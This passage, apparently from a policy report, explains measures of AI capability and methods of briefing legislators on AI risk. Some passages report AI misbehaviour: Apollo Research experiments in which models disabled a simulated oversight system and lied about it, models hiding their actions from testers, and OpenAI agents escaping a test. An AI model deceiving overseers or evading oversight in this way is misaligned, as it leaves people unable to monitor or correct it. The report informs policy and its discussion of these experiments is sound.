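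Whether a 41% success rate is useful also depends on how easily a client can spot failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. A client could try an AI agent first for $20, spend $50 on checking the result, and hire the freelancer whenever the agent fails. The average cost would be $70 plus 59% of $500, or about $365, a saving of more than a quarter. If checking cost $200 instead, the average would rise to about $515, which is more than the freelancer charges.

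Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and got a less flattering result. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the answer to whether AI could do Epoch's work as "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

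In the same month, Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects but did not meet an employer's standard on any task. Both results can be true. Epoch's work required models to find out for themselves what mattered, while a freelance project usually comes with a brief. An employer may also expect more of its staff than a client expects of a freelancer.

The number of requirements per task matters too. Suppose a model meets each requirement 82% of the time, and its failures are independent. It would fully complete 37% of tasks with five requirements, but only 2% of tasks with 20. Real failures aren't independent, and even good employees don't get everything right, but the calculation shows how a model with one level of skill can score far higher on a test with few requirements per task than on one with many. Epoch's result also comes from a small number of tasks at one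 research organisation, so an office with more routine work could well get better results.

### Uneven ability and worn-out benchmarks

AI's abilities are much more uneven than a typical person's. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly check a spreadsheet, but the same can't safely be assumed of an AI. Even the best models have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower score for software engineering (164 to 167). A ministry that compared only the overall scores when choosing a model to modernise its computer systems would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

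Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles. Scores this close to 100% leave almost no room to show that the next model is better. A minister who saw the next model gain only one point might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this stage within two years.

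Scores can be too high as well. A model may have seen a test's questions during training, or its developers may have trained it on very similar ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to teaching to the test for the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Some tests are also poor. In October, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

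Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments fund organisations outside AI companies to keep writing new tests and keep some questions secret. Until such tests are common, an official who sees an impressive score should ask when the test came out, whether its questions were secret and what the best models still get wrong.

### Danger thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities rather than for AGI. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must start safeguards during development. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar thresholds, and all three companies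 revise their frameworks periodically.

To test whether a model could help people make weapons, researchers can give novices a harmless task that requires similar skills. Suppose five out of 100 novices succeed with only the internet, and 15 out of 100 succeed with both the internet and the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but most novices still fail. At present, the company that wants to sell the model usually decides whether such a result counts as "meaningful help".

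A report that a model is below a threshold can give false reassurance, especially if the testers made little effort to bring out its abilities. News that a company has applied stricter safeguards can also make a model sound more dangerous than anyone has shown it to be. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold, though it hadn't confirmed this.

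Outside evaluators can check some of these judgements. METR (2026) evaluated the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to do AI research. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such research. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### What the public cannot see

Public measures describe models that outside researchers have been able to test, and companies often have newer ones. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a third in seven weeks. If the gap were six months, a company's best internal model would have a time horizon about three times as long as that of the best model outsiders had measured.

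METR has also examined, with access to confidential information, how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but without the evidence legislators can't judge how well it supports METR's conclusions. A government could reduce this problem by giving its own cleared experts access to the full evidence.

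### One model in four descriptions

The table describes Claude Fable 5.2 in four ways. The model's level is inferred from Mollick's assessment, and its horizon is inferred from GPT-6 Astra's score of only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. The last row relies on METR's review of Mythos 5.2.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Policy question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Roughly Competent AGI for computer work | How should a national strategy describe AI's overall progress? |
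| Time horizon | Probably a work week or more at 50% success, on software tasks with checkable answers | How soon should the government review its plans? |
| Tests on real work | As good as professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects; below Epoch's staff standard on every task | Which work could a ministry or company try giving to AI, and how much checking would it need? |
| Danger thresholds | Unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research; weapons and cyberattacks need separate tests | Does the model need stronger safeguards before release? |

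A good answer to one of these questions can mislead someone asking another. An agent that can't finish an architect's drawings may still be very good at breaking into a hospital's computers, so a security minister who learned that the model fails 59% of freelance projects might wrongly decide that it wasn't worth protecting from theft.

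## Briefings, demonstrations and exercises for decision-makers

A minister is less likely to make that mistake if someone has explained what each measure is for, usually in a meeting of less than an hour. Campaigners, researchers and parliaments have tried briefings, demonstrations, role-playing games, expert reports and training courses. Any of these can improve a decision-maker's understanding or win their agreement, but doing one doesn't mean it has done the other. Legislators show better understanding if they can answer factual questions more accurately afterwards or explain why experts disagree, while signing a statement shows only that they agree with it. Organisers have mostly counted signatures, attendance and new contacts, so there is little evidence about whether these methods improve understanding.

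### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI gave 140 introductory briefings on superintelligence between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez, who delivered them, reports that 126 were for parliamentarians and 14 for staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

ControlAI asked the people it met to support a short statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction, contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed it by February 2026. In debates in December 2025, some MPs went further and called for a ban on superintelligence. Members of the House of Lords raised the threat in two debates in January, one of them about an international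 moratorium.

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI's briefings were not the only reason for the letter. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills to growing fears that AI systems will escape human control, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that July.

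García Martínez advises people who brief parliamentarians to replace terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions, and to give more background than seems necessary. For example, "Frontier systems may scheme" could become "In laboratory tests, some of the newest AI models have hidden what they were doing from the people testing them." Even the plain version needs an explanation of how developers train a model, or the listener may assume that somebody programmed it to hide things.

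García Martínez now mentions practical steps much earlier in briefings, after a parliamentarian interrupted one to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Parliamentarians who supported the campaign have put questions to ministers, spoken in debates, written articles and introduced colleagues.

Staffers and MPs who saw ControlAI's draft statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word because the experts' warning had used it, and García Martínez now recommends changing a core message only after a lot of negative feedback. The word also sounds more credible from someone else, so García Martínez shows parliamentarians the 2023 statement and its list of signatories instead of asserting that AI could cause extinction. This is honest about where the claim comes from, but a list of famous names shows only that the worry is respectable.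 Parliamentarians still need to hear why the signatories are worried and how likely they think extinction is.

### What the signatures measure

All of this is an advocate's own account, and it measures success by support. By that measure, a parliamentarian who understood the argument but judged the risk too small would count as a failure. García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that parliamentarians understand the issue and care about it. A public stance is good evidence that they are willing to be associated with the campaign, but much weaker evidence that they understand the issue. Some may have signed because a trusted colleague had, or because constituents used ControlAI's tool to email them.

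The statement's success also doesn't show that keeping "extinction" was the best choice. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had backed the campaign. This proved the staffers wrong, but a milder statement might have attracted more lawmakers. ControlAI could have tested this by showing each version to a random half of the people it met.

The campaign had no comparison group either. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also made parliamentarians more interested. A fairer test would brief a random half of 126 parliamentarians who had agreed to a meeting, then give all 126 the same short quiz before briefing the rest. If about half of the unbriefed group could answer a question correctly, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 25 percentage points. That would be a very large change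 in support for a bill, but it is a reasonable target for knowledge of a fact that the briefing explains directly, such as whether engineers program each behaviour. Studies in small legislatures are therefore more likely to detect a briefing's effect on knowledge than on opinion.

### Live demonstrations

Demonstrations are meant to show people who have only seen AI do trivial things what else it can do. García Martínez finds that parliamentarians who have asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style are often surprised by the result, and jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys the coming change better than any polished pitch. But an impressive demonstration can reveal little about other abilities, since a backflip is poor evidence that the robot can load a dishwasher and no evidence about office work.

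García Martínez also recommends a video of under two minutes in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains its experiments on scheming. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about it when questioned. Viewers need to hear about the instruction, or they may think the model did this during ordinary use. They should also know that models which behave this way in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

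Demonstrators can mislead people just by choosing what to show. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and the demonstrator records five attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed. An alarming behaviour that occurs in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A recording of either result would be genuine, but an audience that saw only this recording would badly misjudge how often the model behaves that way. Demonstrators can avoid this by letting the audience choose the task, running it several times and showing the failures.

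The case for demonstrations still depends mostly on anecdotes like these. Surprise is easy to observe but doesn't show that someone has learned anything accurate. A better test would be to have viewers predict how the model will do on ten tasks they haven't seen. If the demonstration helped, their predictions should become more accurate, which for some viewers would mean expecting less of the model.

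### Role-playing exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it so that decision-makers could "stress-test their assumptions", according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game.

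Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In the games, races between players were destabilising, international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and the interests of companies and countries were hard to align. The researchers also identify places where they believe the game taught players how complex the subject is. This testimony is useful, but facilitators can see what players do more easily than what players learn, and they have an interest in believing that their game works.

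Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went further and reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. A game can't validate that alarm, because its designers decide how dangerous the technology is. If the rules cause a disaster whenever a player releases an untested system and rolls a one or a two, a third of those releases will end in disaster, however dangerous real AI is. But a game can show how people behave under its rules. If experienced officials keep racing even after learning that everyone would do better by cooperating, that is a reason to worry about real negotiations. The same caution applies to RAND's exercises about an AGI crisis.

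To test whether a game improves understanding, organisers could ask players to write down their assumptions beforehand and again a month later, then compare their answers with those of people who spent the same time reading a briefing paper. They would have to score the answers for accuracy as well as change, because a game could convince every player that a race is inevitable without making them better informed.

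### The International AI Safety Report

Expert assessments give readers a summary of evidence that no single company or campaign controls. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the best known, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. The full text is more than 150 pages long, excluding references, but an aide who is short of time can read the three-page executive summary.

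Bengio and colleagues often identify the assumption that separates the two sides of a disagreement, which is much more useful than a bare statement that "experts disagree". For example, economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A legislator can ask a witness about both assumptions.

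The report also quantifies some disagreements. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they considered scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about whether AI will become that capable, rather than what would happen if it did.

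For the longer term, the report uses four scenarios from the OECD.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that reasons well about standard problems | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
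| Progress accelerates | Equal to a human remote worker, and matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't give probabilities for them. This avoids false precision, but one minister may assume that each has a 25% chance, and another may pick whichever suits existing policy.

The report's biggest weakness is its age, since it covers evidence published before December 2025. Its first scenario assumes that progress stops soon after 2025, but progress has continued. Experts cited in the report gave even odds that AI would score 55% on the undergraduate-level problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath was 94%. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control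 permanently. An official who quotes that sentence now should at least add that it describes the models of 2025.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a newer assessment, its *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, which may be more useful to legislators than its next annual report, due in time for a meeting in May 2027. Bengio co-signed the message that accompanied the *Preliminary Report*, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

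Ministers do use these documents. García Martínez quotes a 2025 speech in Munich by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who cited the first International AI Safety Report. Kyle said "we must consider the possibility" of risks from the models themselves. He kept the report's qualification, whereas Altman's qualification about curing cancer was dropped between two Senate hearings. One speech can't show how well ministers in general understand the report, but researchers could check many more speeches in the same way.

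### How readers interpret "very likely"

Even a careful assessment can fail if readers misinterpret its words. Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they put no percentage beside "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has a fixed scale for such terms. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

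David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested these terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked people to read sentences from the climate panel's reports and estimate the probability each one was meant to convey. Readers' estimates were less extreme than the panel intended. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Their estimates also varied with their politics and existing beliefs about climate change.

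Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning than giving them a separate table of definitions. Adding the numbers takes very little effort, though the size of the effect could differ for legislators reading about AI, since the participants were members of the public reading about the climate.

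The effect could make decision-makers too cautious or not cautious enough. If an expert calls AGI by 2035 "very likely" and means 95%, a minister who takes it to mean 75% will prepare too little. If an expert calls a disaster "very unlikely" and means 1% a year, a minister who takes it to mean 10% may pay for a safety measure that isn't worth its cost. In the earlier example of a $2 billion measure, the threshold was 2%. "Very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%, so even a minister who interprets it correctly can't tell whether the expert's estimate is above or below the threshold.

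Numbers can sound more precise than the evidence behind them. An expert who isn't sure can give a range, such as 5–20%, and say whether it comes from data, a model or personal judgement.

### Rewriting a claim about AGI

"AGI is very likely within a few years" is hard to use in a policy discussion. It doesn't specify what AI will be able to do, how anyone would check, or when the forecast would have failed. A more useful version might read:

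> By 31 December 2028, at least one AI system on public sale will do work as good as a professional's on 90% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, as judged by human evaluators. One forecaster gives this a 70% chance and another gives it 30%. They disagree mainly about whether AI's rapid progress on work that a computer can check will carry over to work that needs judgement.

The forecasters and their percentages are invented, but the test is real, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% in November 2026 gives readers a starting point. Readers can use the last sentence to see what evidence to look for. If AI improves quickly during 2027 at work that needs judgement, the second forecaster should raise the estimate.

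The new version is also narrower, since a system could pass this test without meeting most definitions of AGI or putting many people out of work. A speaker who wants to make claims about dangerous abilities or unemployment should write each one separately, with its own test, instead of using "AGI" to cover all three.

The rewritten claim takes about half a minute to say aloud, and few people would remember all of it. A speaker could start with a shorter version, such as "Experts put the chance of AI matching professionals on most freelance computer work by the end of 2028 at anywhere from 30% to 70%", and hand over the full text. The short version leaves out the exact test but keeps the capability, the date and the disagreement among experts.

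### Training within parliaments

Parliaments have started running their own AI training for members and staff. In a discussion hosted by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, officials from Austria, Zambia and France described their programmes (IPU, *Building AI literacy in parliaments*, 2026).

In Austria, more than two-thirds of parliamentary staff have completed basic training on what AI can and can't do, the law, and responsible use. France's National Assembly found in 2025 that 41% of its administrative staff were using AI tools. It adopted a charter that bans staff from putting confidential information into cloud-based tools and requires them to disclose AI use to members and check all AI-assisted work. Such a check might have caught the chatbot answer that a congressional aide pasted into the summary of an amendment.

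Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its MPs and staff about AI. It found widespread misconceptions, and 92% of respondents wanted continuous training. It then designed separate courses for MPs, administrative staff and IT professionals. It also recruited enthusiastic MPs and staff to try new tools and tell colleagues about them, because people found their peers more convincing than the IT department.

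The survey gives Zambia a baseline for measuring progress, though the union's summary includes no results from a second survey. Some of the baseline is also self-reported. For example, 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical issues, but they may be wrong. A few factual questions, asked before and after the course, would be more informative. Austria's completion rate similarly doesn't measure what people learned.

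These programmes mostly teach people to use AI tools safely at work, which is valuable but different from teaching them to judge a forecast of AGI. A course that concentrates on chatbots' mistakes could even lead people to underrate AI. A short unit on how quickly models have improved and why forecasts differ would help. Parliaments are well placed to provide it because their staff serve every party and have nothing to sell. They also have to deal with very different attitudes to AI. A participant from the UK Parliament estimated that a third of its members and staff were enthusiastic, a third were curious but unsure, and a third thought it was hype.

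### Five-minute briefings by researchers

Researchers can also go to Parliament directly. At Evidence Week 2026, organised by the charity Sense about Science, six teams at a time held informal talks in a room off Westminster Hall. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how Oxford's AI Governance Initiative spent months preparing to explain in under five minutes how Britain could secure access to frontier AI.

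Few conversations followed the script. Some visitors knew a great deal about AI infrastructure, while others were new to the basic concepts. They asked about security, growth, skills or international partnerships, depending on their responsibilities. The researchers had to keep adjusting how technical their explanations were, and were glad to have brought a large team with varied expertise.

Wymes thinks the most valuable result may have been the relationships that began there, since many visitors exchanged contact details. This is plausible, because a legislator who can phone a researcher when a bill arrives may get more from that call than from the original five minutes. But contact details are another indirect measure. The organisers could have added a more direct one by asking each visitor to write down the main point and one thing that remained uncertain.

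### Gaining attention without misinforming people

Campaigners have good reason to want a striking message, because they need to persuade decision-makers to attend a briefing. The risk is that this message is also what people remember from it.

ControlAI's campaign home page, *Superintelligent AI*, leads with the claim that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war as risks that should be a global priority, but it didn't compare the size of those risks. Someone could sign it while thinking that AI was much less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

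ControlAI's headline could have been accurate without being longer. "Top AI scientists say preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority" has the same number of words and is still alarming. Accuracy may not reduce attention much either, since factual emails engaged American state legislators about as well as stories did.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the qualification is the complicated part of the message. ControlAI's claim that superintelligence can't be developed safely, for example, is easy to repeat. "Some leading experts think we couldn't control superintelligence, others think we could, and nobody has shown how" is nearly as easy to repeat, and it makes clear that the question is open. It would probably win less support for a ban, which is a disadvantage for ControlAI but not for a legislator who wants to understand the subject.

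More time with each parliamentarian would also help. ControlAI has held over 150 meetings with parliamentarians and their teams, but 140 were introductory, so most people it briefed have probably had only one formal session. A short follow-up a month later could begin by asking the parliamentarian to explain the issue in their own words. If they remember the word "extinction" but not that experts disagree about how likely it is, the rest of the session could cover that disagreement.
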